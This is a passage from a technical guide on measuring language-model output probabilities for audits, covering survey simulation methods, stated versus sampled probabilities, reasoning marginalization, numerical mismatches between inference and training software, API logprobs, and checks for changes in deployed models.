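Researchers who use models to simulate survey respondents need a distribution of answers, so their choice of method matters. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight methods on four political surveys from the United States and Germany. They gave ten open-weight models a description of each real respondent and asked for that person's answer, which produced 32 million simulated responses. For the two reasoning models, they read the first token after the reasoning.

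The table shows six of the methods. The second column shows how well the largest models' answers agreed when the researchers changed the labels or order of the options. A value of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The last two columns show the change in total variation distance between the simulated and human answers, compared with the first-token method. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, so it is 0.15 between a 75–25 split and a 60–40 split. A negative value means the simulated answers were closer to the human ones than with the first-token method.

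| Method | Agreement | German vote, 2017 | German vote, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.27 | baseline | baseline |
| First token, with only the options allowed | 0.53 | +0.04 | −0.07 |
| Token after "My answer is" | 0.32 | −0.12 | −0.20 |
| Written choice in a fixed format | 0.74 | −0.17 | −0.29 |
| Free reply, classified afterwards | 0.76 | −0.17 | −0.31 |
| Percentages written by the model | 0.60 | −0.22 | −0.30 |

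The two small changes in the second row are not statistically significant. The first-token methods were also more likely to give invalid answers, especially with reasoning models and small models. Ahnert and colleagues recommend against using first-token methods for this purpose.

The other methods were not always better than first-token probabilities. For votes in the 2016 US election, none came significantly closer to the human distribution, and some were significantly further away. With models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, first-token answers were the most consistent when the options changed, although no method did well.

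These results measure how closely the answers resemble people's answers, not how accurately a method describes the model. If a model almost always answers "yes" but the population is divided, an exact measurement of the model's behaviour will score poorly. A less accurate method could score better by making the model's answers look more divided than they are.

Requiring a fixed format also changes the distribution being measured. If software allowed the small model to produce only "Yes" or "No" as its first token, sampled replies would be "No" 8.16% of the time, exactly as the shortcut predicts. That agreement would only confirm that sampling and scoring used the same restriction. The unrestricted model could still answer "no" at a different rate.

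### Probabilities that the model writes down

The last method in the table is to ask the model for percentages, such as "yes: 70%, no: 30%". The 70% is part of the text the model writes, and the model has some probability of writing that text. Nothing in how the model generates replies forces the 70% to match the model's likelihood of answering "yes" when asked directly, or the frequency of "yes" in sampled answers.

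*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) tested this difference in a pilot that asked Llama 3.3 70B where a traveller from Indianapolis would fly, with 300 airports to choose from. When asked for a single destination 300 times at temperature 0.2, the model always answered Chicago O'Hare. At temperature 1, it answered O'Hare 97% of the time and Chicago Midway the other 3%. When asked for percentages about 20 times at each temperature, it named 34 or 35 destinations in total.

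The two results differ by far more than sampling error could explain. At temperature 1, the five most popular airports together had only 46% of the stated probability, so the airports other than O'Hare and Midway had at least 54%. None of these other airports came up in 300 single choices, so by the rule of three, their combined probability of being chosen is below 1% with 95% confidence.

Huang and colleagues conclude that repeated single choices fail to capture the structure of the distribution, and they use stated percentages for the rest of their study. But for an auditor who wants to know which airport the model will recommend, the single choices measure this directly, while the percentages give a badly wrong prediction. The pilot covered only one model and one departure airport, so it doesn't show how large the gap between the two measures usually is.

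Stated percentages can also vary from one reply to the next. For Indianapolis at temperature 0.2, the first reply named 19 destinations, and 20 replies together named 32. As with any other output, an analyst has to sample several replies to describe what the model typically states.

In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) compared the percentages that models stated with the probabilities the models gave to the option letters. They asked three models, each with 32 to 72 billion parameters, to answer World Values Survey questions as a typical person from a given country. The most likely answer differed between the two distributions on 37% of the questions.

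A wider test with six models and three sets of survey questions also measured how evenly each distribution spread its probability, from 0 (all on one option) to 1 (equal for every option). The average was 0.32 for the option letters, 0.85 for the stated percentages and 0.75 for people. The probabilities of the letters were therefore much more concentrated than the human answers, and the stated percentages were slightly more even.

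This evenness can raise a model's score without any knowledge of the country. Among 66 countries and regions, Mongolia had the second-best match with the percentages that OLMo 3.1 32B stated when it wasn't asked to represent anyone. The model had seen almost no Mongolian text, and Liu and colleagues attribute the match to Mongolian survey answers being spread almost evenly. When they compared only the most likely answer with the most common human one, stated percentages did about as well as option letters, so most of the percentages' advantage in the overall comparison came from the shape of the distribution.

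Liu and colleagues call the distribution over option letters the model's behaviour, but it covers only a narrow kind of behaviour. Their prompt demanded a single character, and they took the most probable letter as the answer instead of sampling free replies. They claim that a model may never output the answer with the highest stated percentage. This is true of greedy decoding, but at temperature 1 an option with a probability of 0.1 would still appear in a tenth of the replies.

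They also propose a compromise, a weighted average of the two distributions. For example, if option A has a probability of 0.9 by its letter and 0.4 in the stated percentages, giving the letters a weight of 0.3 yields 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55. Option A stays the most likely answer, and the distribution is less extreme than the letter probabilities. On average, this raised agreement with the most probable letter from 71.6% to 95.6% of questions, but increased the distance from the human answers from 0.288 to 0.338. The weighted average may be useful for simulating a survey, but it doesn't predict how often the model will give any answer.

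Generating one answer for each simulated person produces another distribution, whose spread comes partly from differences between the prompts. Newer models still seem to give answers with too little variety. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on predicting how people answer questions and play economic games. General-purpose models tended to underestimate how much people differ, even when they predicted the average well.

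### Summing over the reasoning

Reasoning models write a long text to themselves before they answer. The probability of an answer then depends on which reasoning came first. If $x$ is the prompt and $z$ is a reasoning text, the overall probability of an answer is

$$p(\text{answer} \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(\text{answer} \mid x, z)$$

Each term is the probability of one reasoning text multiplied by the probability of the answer after it. Suppose a model uses one of two lines of reasoning. It follows reasoning A with probability 0.7 and then answers "yes" with probability 0.95. It follows reasoning B with probability 0.3 and then answers "yes" with probability 0.10. The total is

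$$0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.10 = 0.695$$

An analyst who generates only the most likely reasoning and scores the answer after it will get 0.95, which implies that the model answers "no" in about 5% of its replies. It actually does so in 30.5%. Scoring the answer with the reasoning left out is no more reliable, because it measures what the model does after an empty reasoning text, which the model might never write on its own.

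Nobody can compute the whole sum for a real model, and even the most likely long text contributes a negligible part of it. Reasoning A and B in the example therefore each stand for a large group of texts. In practice, one samples reasoning texts from the model and averages the results.

For each sampled text, the analyst can either let the model write an answer and count it, or compute the exact probability of the answer. The second option is Rao-Blackwellization. Counting sampled answers gives a variance per draw of 0.695 × 0.305 = 0.212. This has two parts:

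- Variation in the answer after a given reasoning text: 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.060.
- Variation between reasoning texts: 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.95 − 0.10)² = 0.152.

Exact scoring removes only the first part, which cuts the variance by about 28%. An estimate from 100 scored reasoning texts is as precise as one from 140 sampled answers. This is still worthwhile because scoring a short answer takes very little compute compared with writing the reasoning. But the saving is much smaller than the 35-fold saving in the earlier example of a model that explains its answer, where the probability of "no" was similar after every explanation.

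Sampling more answers after the same reasoning has the same limit. The table compares four ways to estimate the 0.695.

| Reasoning texts | Answers after each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | scored exactly | 0.039 |
| 100 | 1 sampled | 0.046 |
| 10 | 10 sampled | 0.126 |
| 1 | 100 sampled | 0.390 |

The last three rows all have 100 answers, but only the second row has 100 independent draws. If the single reasoning text in the last row is of type A, about 95 of the 100 answers will be "yes". The binomial formula then gives a standard error of about 0.02, although the estimate is wrong by more than 0.25. An analyst with limited resources should therefore use them to sample new reasoning texts.

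Decoding settings apply to the reasoning as well as the answer. Suppose one token decides between reasoning A and B, and another decides the answer. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of A rises from 0.7 to 0.845, and the probability of "yes" becomes 0.997 after A and 0.012 after B. The overall probability of "yes" is then 0.844. If the analyst samples the reasoning at temperature 1 and adjusts only the answer, the result is 0.702. Most of the temperature's effect comes from the choice of reasoning, so changing the settings usually requires generating new reasoning texts, whereas a fixed output only needs rescoring.

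All of this requires access to the reasoning. Without it, analysts have to sample complete replies.

### Bounding the answer after each reasoning text

Wadhwa and colleagues applied their search program, BEAVER, to the answers of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. They took ten prompts from each of their tests on toxic text and insecure code, and sampled 50 reasoning texts per prompt. For each text, they computed deterministic bounds on the probability that the answer would violate the requirement. They used the same categories as in their main experiments, with a threshold of 10%.

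| Model | Task | Risky | Safe | Undecided | Prompts with both risky and safe results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 14B | Toxic text | 238 | 50 | 212 | 7 of 10 |
| R1-Distill 14B | Insecure code | 230 | 81 | 189 | 9 of 10 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | Toxic text | 110 | 1 | 389 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | Insecure code | 365 | 135 | 0 | 5 of 10 |

The last column shows that one reasoning text is not enough. Most of R1-Distill's prompts were risky after some reasoning texts and safe after others, so an auditor who sampled only one text could have reached either conclusion. Only one of Qwen3's 500 results on toxic text was safe and most were undecided, so its zero there does not mean that its answers were consistent. Ten prompts are also too few to estimate a rate precisely, since seven out of ten gives a 95% interval from 35% to 93%.

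Wadhwa and colleagues also asked whether the reasoning shows that a risky answer is coming. On toxic text, 6 of the 103 R1-Distill reasoning texts that ended with a decision to refuse (5.8%) still led to a risky answer, as did 9 of 301 for Qwen3 (3.0%). When the reasoning did not end in a refusal, the answer was risky 58% of the time for R1-Distill and 51% for Qwen3. The reasoning therefore strongly predicts whether the answer is risky, which supports the idea that much of the variation lies between reasoning texts.

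But the two low percentages are minimums. The search could certify the answer following a refusal as safe in only 45 of R1-Distill's 103 cases and one of Qwen3's 301. Most of the others stayed undecided because refusals can be worded in so many ways.

Reading the reasoning was much less useful for insecure code. When the reasoning contained draft code that passed the security check, the final answer was still risky 22% of the time for R1-Distill and 49% of the time for Qwen3. In the cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the draft passed because it stopped before the line that the benchmark marks as insecure, and the answer then included that line.

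The bounds for each answer are certain, but they apply only when the answer follows that particular reasoning text. An auditor can estimate bounds on the overall probability for a prompt by averaging the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately over the sampled texts. These averages have a sampling error, since another 50 texts would give different values. Each bound lies between 0 and 1, so the standard error of an average over 50 texts is at most about 0.07.

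The categories in the table are much less informative than such averages. For R1-Distill on toxic text, 238 of 500 answers had a violation probability above 10%, so the average over all 500 is above about 4.8%. The 50 safe results mean the average is at most 91%. The number of reasoning texts that lead to a risky answer is therefore not enough to tell how often the model will write something toxic.

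## Checking that the scored model is the one that was sampled

The likelihoods in the earlier sections are exact for the sampled model only if the program that computes the logprobs produces the same next-token distributions as the program that generated the text. These are often different programs. An auditor may sample replies from a fast server and score them later with a research library, and the two can give the same token different probabilities even when they load identical weights. A computed likelihood is therefore exact only for the computation that produced it, on the hardware and software used.

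### Why identical weights give different probabilities

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so a total can depend on the order of the terms. BF16, the 16-bit format that most language models use, keeps about eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers, and 257 rounds to 256. So (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Real programs usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which makes the errors much smaller, but a forward pass involves billions of additions.

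Different kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU, split long sums into blocks in different ways. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) points out that the split can also change with the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. The logprobs of one user's reply can therefore depend on how busy the server is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with greedy decoding. In theory all the replies should have been identical, but there were 80 different ones.

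Rescoring a text also differs from generating it because teacher forcing processes all positions in parallel instead of one token at a time. Many servers save memory through quantization, which stores the weights or intermediate results in 8 or even 4 bits. Quantization usually changes the logits much more than a different order of addition does.

Mixture-of-experts models have layers with many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding error can change which one the router picks, and the difference then passes through all later layers. *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the logits from two programs for a mixture-of-experts model and for a dense model, which has no experts. The dense model's differences were all close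 to zero, as expected from rounding. Most of the mixture-of-experts model's differences were also close to zero, but a few were very large, and these became more common when the two programs chose different experts in more layers.

### Measurements from reinforcement learning

The best data on these gaps come from reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own replies. One program, the inference engine, generates the replies quickly. Another, the training engine, rescores every token and updates the weights. Each training run therefore compares a sampler with a scorer on millions of tokens.

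In one example from *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch*, Qwen3 8B wrote a sentence with greedy decoding that began "The problem states that". Most tokens had almost the same logprob in the inference and training engines. After "states", however, the most likely continuation in the training engine was a colon and a line break, with a probability of 0.56, so greedy decoding there would have produced a different text.

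During the training of Qwen3 1.7B, the average gap per token was small, but the largest gap in a batch came close to 1.0. By the paper's own formula, this is a difference in logprobs, although the paper describes it as a difference in probability. A logprob gap of that size means that one engine gave the token about 2.7 times the probability that the other did.

Even larger gaps are possible. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) subtracted the inference engine's probability for each token from the training engine's. Early in training, the most extreme differences were about −0.9 in one software framework and −1.0 in another. The inference engine gave these tokens probabilities close to 1, while the training engine gave them probabilities close to 0.

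They also measured whole replies by sampling 32 answers to each question from two sets of competition mathematics problems, at temperature 1 and without top-p, and rescoring them in a training engine with the same weights. With BF16, the gap between a reply's two logprobs grew with the length of the reply. With FP16, an older 16-bit format that keeps three more binary digits, the gap was about 24 times smaller. For example, if a reply's logprob is off by 2.4 in BF16, its probability is wrong by a factor of 11. If the gap were 24 times smaller, the logprob would be off by 0.1 and the probability by about 10%.

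The problem did not show up in benchmark scores. On one of the two sets, the model scored 62.4% in both BF16 and the 32-bit format FP32, and 63.1% in FP16. A server can therefore match the reference model's accuracy even when its replies are poorly suited to exact scoring.

Small gaps between the inference engine's logprobs and the training engine's can seriously damage a training run. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* introduces VeXact, an inference engine whose logprobs match the training engine's bit for bit. With an ordinary inference engine, the average training reward of a 30-billion-parameter model fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, while with VeXact it rose to 0.753. This collapse is weak evidence that a single measurement with the same software would be far off, because errors in training feed back into the weights, which doesn't happen in a one-time audit.

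### Which tokens have the largest errors

The size of the error depends on how probable the token is. Let $q$ be the sampler's probability for a token and $p$ the scorer's. Yu and colleagues express the gap as a difference in log-odds:

$$\varepsilon = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}, \qquad \frac{p}{q} = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. If the scorer gives the token a probability of 0.99, the two probabilities differ by only 0.1%. If it gives the token a probability of 0.01, they differ by about 10%. Yu and colleagues found that, in a mixture-of-experts model, the distribution of $\varepsilon$ hardly changed with the token's probability, so unlikely tokens had the largest relative errors. Probabilities measured for memorized text, where nearly every token is likely, are therefore more reliable than those for rare outputs, which often contain several unlikely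 tokens.

The scorer also tends to give replies a slightly lower probability, on average, than the sampler did. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* that this usually happens when the sampler draws an unlikely token, because a token is more likely to be drawn when rounding has raised its probability. Their proof assumes independent random noise in each logit, but the average result doesn't depend on this. If $q$ is the sampler's probability for a token and $p$ is the scorer's, the average of $\ln q - \ln p$ over sampled tokens is the KL divergence between the two distributions, which is never negative.

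### How small errors add up

The logprob of a reply is a sum over its tokens, so the per-token errors add up. Over 1,000 tokens, a constant error of 0.001 per token adds up to 1, which changes the probability by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7. Independent errors partly cancel. If each has a standard deviation of 0.01, their sum over 1,000 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.32. An error of one standard deviation changes the probability by a factor of about 1.4.

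| Length of output | Constant error of 0.001 per token | Independent errors of 0.01, at one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| 100 tokens | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 tokens | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 tokens | about 22,000 | 2.7 |

A constant error is the worse of the two for long outputs, even if it starts out ten times smaller. An auditor comparing a sample of logprobs from both programs should therefore check the average signed difference as well as the average absolute difference.

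These factors apply to individual texts. The probability of an event that covers many outputs usually changes much less, because the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1 in each program, so some will be too high and others too low. With the independent errors above and 1,000 tokens, the total logprob error is roughly normally distributed, and an event's probability can differ between the two programs by at most about 13 percentage points. The difference is that large only if the event consists of exactly the outputs that are more probable in one program than in the other. There is no reason to expect this of an ordinary event, such as "the reply is a refusal".

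### Scoring the wrong distribution, text or weights

*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) lists several mismatches unrelated to rounding that the software should remove before anyone tries to correct the numbers statistically.

One possible mismatch is that the reported logprob comes from a different distribution than the one that produced the token. A server may sample the token after applying top-p but report its probability from before. If the cut-off keeps 98% of the probability at each position, as in the earlier top-k example, a 50-token sequence would look 2.7 times less probable than it was. To fix this, the server only has to report probabilities from the distribution it sampled from.

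The sampler prevents retokenization by passing on its tokens instead of only the text. Selecting replies by outcome or length before scoring them is also a problem, because the remaining replies are no longer a random sample of the model's output.

The sampler and scorer can also have different weights. In reinforcement learning this happens when the inference engine keeps using an old copy of the model while the training engine updates its own. For an audit, the equivalent is a provider that updates its model between the sampling and the scoring. Li, Zhou and Lan separate this effect from numerical error by computing a third logprob, with the scorer's software and the sampler's old weights:

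$$\underbrace{\ln p_{\text{new}} - \ln q_{\text{old}}}_{\text{total gap}} = \underbrace{\ln p_{\text{new}} - \ln p_{\text{old}}}_{\text{change of weights}} + \underbrace{\ln p_{\text{old}} - \ln q_{\text{old}}}_{\text{numerical error}}$$

For example, suppose a token has a logprob of −1.24 in the sampler, −1.25 in the scorer with the old weights, and −1.20 in the scorer with the new ones. The total gap is 0.04. The new weights contribute +0.05 and numerical error contributes −0.01. Comparing only the first and last values would not show that these partly cancel.

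In the experiments, the numerical error stayed roughly constant during training, while the effect of old weights grew with every update. The experiments used two Qwen models with fewer than two billion parameters and ran for only 40 steps, so the numerical error might change more over a longer run. But the split between the two effects is exact for any model, as long as the old weights are still available.

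### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to record each token and its logprob when the sampler draws it. The text then doesn't have to be rescored to find its probability under the sampling program. The logprobs should be stored in 32 bits, because BF16 numbers between 1 and 2 are almost 0.008 apart, and rounding that coarsely would add a new error. The recorded values describe only the system that produced the reply, so comparing it with another model still requires scoring the reply with that model.

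| Remedy | What it addresses | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Save the sampler's tokens and logprobs | Retokenization and rescoring errors | Some storage; needs a sampler that reports logprobs |
| Use the same model code and batch-invariant kernels | Differences in the order of additions | Slower generation; needs the same software and type of GPU |
| Run both programs in FP16 | Most of the rounding gap | No loss of speed in tests, but numbers above about 65,500 overflow |
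| Generate in FP32 | Rounding in the sampler | Nearly three times slower |
| Reuse the sampler's choice of experts | Different routing | The sampler has to record the experts for every token |
| Reweight by $p/q$ | Bias from the remaining gap | An extra forward pass, about 25% of the training cost; high variance |

Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. VeXact combines them with shared model code to get identical logprobs in both engines. The fixed order makes these kernels somewhat slower than ordinary ones, which adapt to the workload. An auditor who runs an open model can accept the slowdown for a moderate number of replies, but can't make a company's API use batch-invariant kernels.

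FP16 is the simplest change for people who run both programs themselves. Qi and colleagues warn that its limited range could cause trouble with extremely large models. FP16 reduces the gap but isn't guaranteed to eliminate it, and one of the two frameworks they tested still had occasional spikes.

Reweighting is importance sampling with the server's version of the model as the proposal, so it also has high variance when the weights are uneven. Yu and colleagues measured the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ on a mixture-of-experts model after training. Its average was about 7, but the average of its square was 9.2 million, so a few tokens with enormous values dominated. They therefore cap the weights, which limits the variance but leaves some bias. In an audit, a few very large weights also indicate that the two programs disagree badly on some tokens, and examining those tokens may be more useful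 than correcting for the disagreement.

### Logprobs from an API

API customers usually can't choose the kernels or the number format, and have to work with whatever the provider returns. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of OpenRouter endpoints returned logprobs. Of these, the Fireworks AI and Microsoft Azure endpoints listed the 5 most likely tokens at each position, the xAI endpoints listed 8, and the rest listed 20.

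Such limits can change without warning. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. An auditor should check the provider's current documentation before a study and record the limits with the data.

An auditor can't score a token exactly if it isn't in the API's list of logprobs. The API also returns logprobs for text the model has just generated, so to score a chosen text, the auditor needs a way to supply its beginning and request the next token. Otherwise, the auditor can read an answer's probability only at positions in text the model happens to generate.

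The returned logprobs may also describe the distribution either before or after the decoding settings are applied. A simple test is to send the same prompt at two temperatures. In the small yes-or-no model, "No" has a logprob of −2.53 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the API should return about −2.53 again if it reports logprobs from before the temperature adjustment, or −4.85 if it reports them from after. Top-p is harder to check this way, because a cut-off of 0.95 changes the logprob of "No" only from −2.53 to −2.51. It is easier to look for "Well", which the cut-off removes.

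Each setting needs several requests, because API logprobs vary even when nothing has changed. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 for two weeks, and the logprob of each possible first token fluctuated around an average. Reporting a single API logprob to four decimal places can therefore give a false impression of precision.

When a model's reasoning is hidden, the API may return no logprobs for the reasoning tokens, and any logprob for the visible answer depends on text that the customer can't see. In the earlier example with two lines of reasoning, two identical requests could return logprobs of −0.05 and −2.30 for "yes", and neither would measure how often the model gives that answer. The auditor also can't rescore the answer on another system without the reasoning text.

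### Detecting a change in a served model

Noisy logprobs are still good enough to show that a model has changed. The method that Chauvin and colleagues call logprob tracking compares two periods, or two endpoints, as follows:

1. Send the same one-letter prompt several times in each period, and request a single token of output with its list of logprobs.
2. Average the logprobs of each listed token within each period. If a token is missing from a list, use the lowest value on that list.
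3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all tokens.
4. Shuffle the responses between the two periods many times, and count how often the shuffled data give a difference at least as large as the real one.

If this rarely happens, random fluctuation is an unlikely explanation. The researchers tested the method on 290 altered versions of five open models with up to 8 billion parameters, using ten responses from each version. They measured accuracy with the AUC, the chance that an altered model gets a higher score than an unaltered one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

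| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of sampled replies | 0.670 | $146 |

The 95% intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the clearest advantage of logprob tracking is its lower cost. It could often detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but it was less reliable at detecting LoRA, a type of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes to the weights.

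Nobody outside the company knows when a real API has changed, so Chauvin and colleagues set a very strict threshold of 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's usual variation. Of the 37 suspected changes they found, 34 were on endpoints serving open-weight models. An endpoint can change even when the model's weights are public, because the provider still chooses the software, the number format and the system prompt.

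The method can't distinguish a new model from a new GPU, and it can miss a change that affects only later tokens, such as a setting that makes replies shorter. In an audit, it is most useful as a warning. If it detects a change between the sampling and the scoring, the two sets of results may describe different systems.

With an open model, an auditor can also compare the provider's output with a trusted copy. Karvonen and colleagues do this using the seed from which sampling software gets its random numbers. If the auditor knows the seed, the trusted copy should choose the same token at nearly every position, and in their tests more than 98% of tokens matched. They score each mismatch by how strongly the trusted copy preferred its own token. With 300 tokens of output, these scores separated models quantized to 4 bits from correct ones almost perfectly (AUC above 0.999).

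This approach also checks how tokens are drawn, which logprobs alone can't do. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that prevented the most likely tokens from being drawn and went unnoticed for weeks. Exact scoring would have given the probabilities of a correctly working model, which didn't match the outputs users received. If the provider doesn't share the seed, the auditor can send greedy requests instead, but these don't test the random draw. Differences between GPU types also make small faults harder to detect. For a mixture-of-experts model, the normal differences between two types were large enough to obscure a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

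### Comparing deployment variants

An auditor who knows that the deployed version differs from the tested one still needs to know how much the difference could change the result. *Integral Probability Boundaries* gives a way to bound that change without grading any replies from the deployed version. The auditor samples replies from the tested version, scores each one under both versions, and divides its probability under the deployed version by its probability under the tested version.

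Suppose a new server slightly changes the small yes-or-no model:

| Output | Original probability | Deployed probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well no | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.00 |
| No | 0.08 | 0.09 | 1.125 |
| Well yes | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Yes | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.978 |

The probability of an event that had probability 0.09 in the original version increases most if the event consists of the outputs with the highest ratios, "Well no" and "No", which together have a probability of 0.11 in the deployed version. It decreases most if the event consists only of outputs with the lowest ratio, which gives 0.09 × 0.978 = 0.088. The event's probability after deployment must therefore be between 0.088 and 0.11, whatever the grader looks for. With a real model, the auditor estimates these limits from a sample of replies, so they have sampling error.

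The paper tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, with 512-token replies to three sets of harmful requests. The original model ran in BF16 in a common research library. The three deployed variants were an ordinary version run on the vLLM inference engine and two versions quantized to 8 and 4 bits. The limits for the vLLM version were fairly narrow, and on one set of requests they stayed within 5 percentage points of the original model's rate of harmful replies.

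For the quantized versions, the limits were too wide to replace a new test. In one case, the measured rate for the 4-bit version was almost as low as the lower limit, so the wide range was at least partly justified. The paper suggests auditing the model again when the limits are wide.

Even when the limits are narrow for common events, they may be unreliable for rare ones. In a sample of 1,000 replies, an event with a probability of 0.0001 corresponds to a tenth of a reply, so its upper limit depends only on the reply with the highest ratio. Another sample could easily contain a reply with a much higher ratio, especially when the outputs are hundreds of tokens long. An auditor who has measured a one-in-10,000 risk on a research system should therefore measure it again on the deployed one.

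## Finding out why an exact value and a sampled rate disagree

A mismatch between two pieces of software is only one of the reasons why an exact value and a sampled rate can differ, and many of the others are easier to find. An auditor who sees a gap can look for the cause in this order:

1. Write down the event, prompt, decoding settings, software and grader for both measurements.
2. Test whether the gap is larger than sampling error.
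3. Rescore the sampled outputs, using the tokens that the sampler saved.
4. Compare the frequencies of a few common short outputs with their exact probabilities.
5. Change one factor at a time until the gap closes.

The first four steps need no new samples, so they cost very little.

### Writing down both measurements

For the small yes-or-no model, the record might look like this:

| | Exact value | Sampled rate |
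|---|---|---|
| Event | the outputs "No" and "Well no" | replies that the grader labels "no" |
| Prompt | question with the chat template | question only; the server adds the template |
| Decoding settings | temperature 1, no cut-off | none given in the request |
| Software | research library | inference server |
| Grader | none | rule that looks for the word "no" |

Of the possible causes, the decoding settings are the most suspect, because a request that omits them doesn't always run at temperature 1 with no cut-off. According to the *Sampling Parameters* documentation for SGLang, an inference engine, the server by default takes several settings from the model's configuration file. An auditor who leaves out the temperature may therefore get the one set in that file.

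The server's logprobs may not show whether sampling settings caused the disagreement. By default, vLLM returns logprobs from the model's raw output, before it applies temperature, penalties or cut-offs, so they look the same whatever those settings are. Its `--logprobs-mode` option switches to the processed values.

### Eight "no" answers in 1,000 samples

The exact probability of a "no" answer is 0.09, so 1,000 samples should contain about 90. Suppose the auditor counts only 8, a rate of 0.008. The standard error is 0.009, so the gap of 0.082 is about nine standard errors, which is too large to be due to chance.

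This standard error is calculated from the exact value, because the test measures how surprising the count would be if the exact value were right. Using the sampled rate instead would give 0.0028 and make the gap look like 29 standard errors. If the expected number of hits is below about ten, a Clopper-Pearson interval around the sampled rate is a safer test.

Recalculating the exact value at a temperature of 0.5 gives 0.008, which predicts 8 answers in 1,000 and could explain the gap. But a grader that recognized only one "no" in eleven would also report about 8. The auditor can tell the two explanations apart by counting the copies of "No" in the ungraded texts. The sample should contain about 80 if the temperature was 1, and about 8 if it was 0.5.

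### Testing the settings with the sampled tokens

With a real model, the auditor can't list every output in the event and recalculate its probability. But rescoring the sampled tokens can still test the assumed settings. Let $p_t(i)$ be the probability of token $i$ at position $t$ under those settings. The entropy at that position, which is the average value of $-\ln p_t$ if the settings are right, is

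$$H_t = -\sum_i p_t(i) \ln p_t(i)$$

The auditor computes the following difference for each reply and averages it over the sample:

$$D = \sum_t \bigl[-\ln p_t(y_t) - H_t\bigr]$$

If the sampler and the scorer use the same distribution, the expected value of $D$ is 0. A negative average means the sampler chose likely tokens more often than the assumed settings predict. The table shows the test results for two samples of 1,000 replies from the small model.

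| Sample | Settings assumed when scoring | Average of $D$ | Distance from 0 in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 992 "Yes", 8 "No" | temperature 1 | −0.250 | 9.6 |
| 992 "Yes", 8 "No" | temperature 0.5 | −0.003 | 0.2 |
| 918 "Yes", 82 "No" | temperature 1 | −0.071 | 2.7 |
| 918 "Yes", 82 "No" | top-p 0.95 | +0.001 | less than 0.1 |

The test doesn't need a grader or a definition of the event. In a simpler version, Karvonen and colleagues averaged $-\ln p$ over the sampled tokens and compared the result with the average for text from trusted servers. They recommend this version when the provider doesn't share its random seed. It detected wrong temperatures and serious sampler bugs, but for some faults, such as quantization, it needed roughly 5 to 10 times as many samples as their seed-based score.

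They also warn that the average depends on the text. A model that counts upwards gives each token a higher probability than one that writes random numbers, even if both sample correctly. Subtracting $H_t$ at each position corrects for this difference.

### Eighty-two "no" answers in 1,000 samples

If top-p 0.95 is active, the event has a probability of 0.0816. The auditor might miss this and conclude that the two measurements agree, because a count of 82 is only 0.9 standard errors below the expected 90.

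The event rate is a weak test of this. With about 4,700 samples, the expected gap reaches two standard errors, but the auditor would still miss it about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 9,000 samples.

Checking the first words of the 1,000 stored replies is a quicker way to tell whether the cut-off is active. Without a cut-off, about 20 replies should begin with "Well". If none does, the cut-off is almost certainly active, since the chance of getting none without it is about two in a billion. Even one such reply would rule out top-p 0.95 in this model.

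Short outputs are best for such comparisons because they turn up often and their exact probabilities are easy to compute. The auditor should choose the outputs before looking at the counts. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

### Causes and the tests that isolate them

| Cause | Direction of the error | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding settings | Exact value too high or too low | Rescore the saved tokens under other settings |
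| Tokenization | Exact value usually too low | Score the saved tokens instead of the text, and add other token sequences that spell it |
| Omitted wordings | Exact value too low | Read the sampled hits and score every wording that the list lacks |
| Unscored reasoning | Exact value too high or too low | Sample new reasoning texts and average the answer's probability after each |
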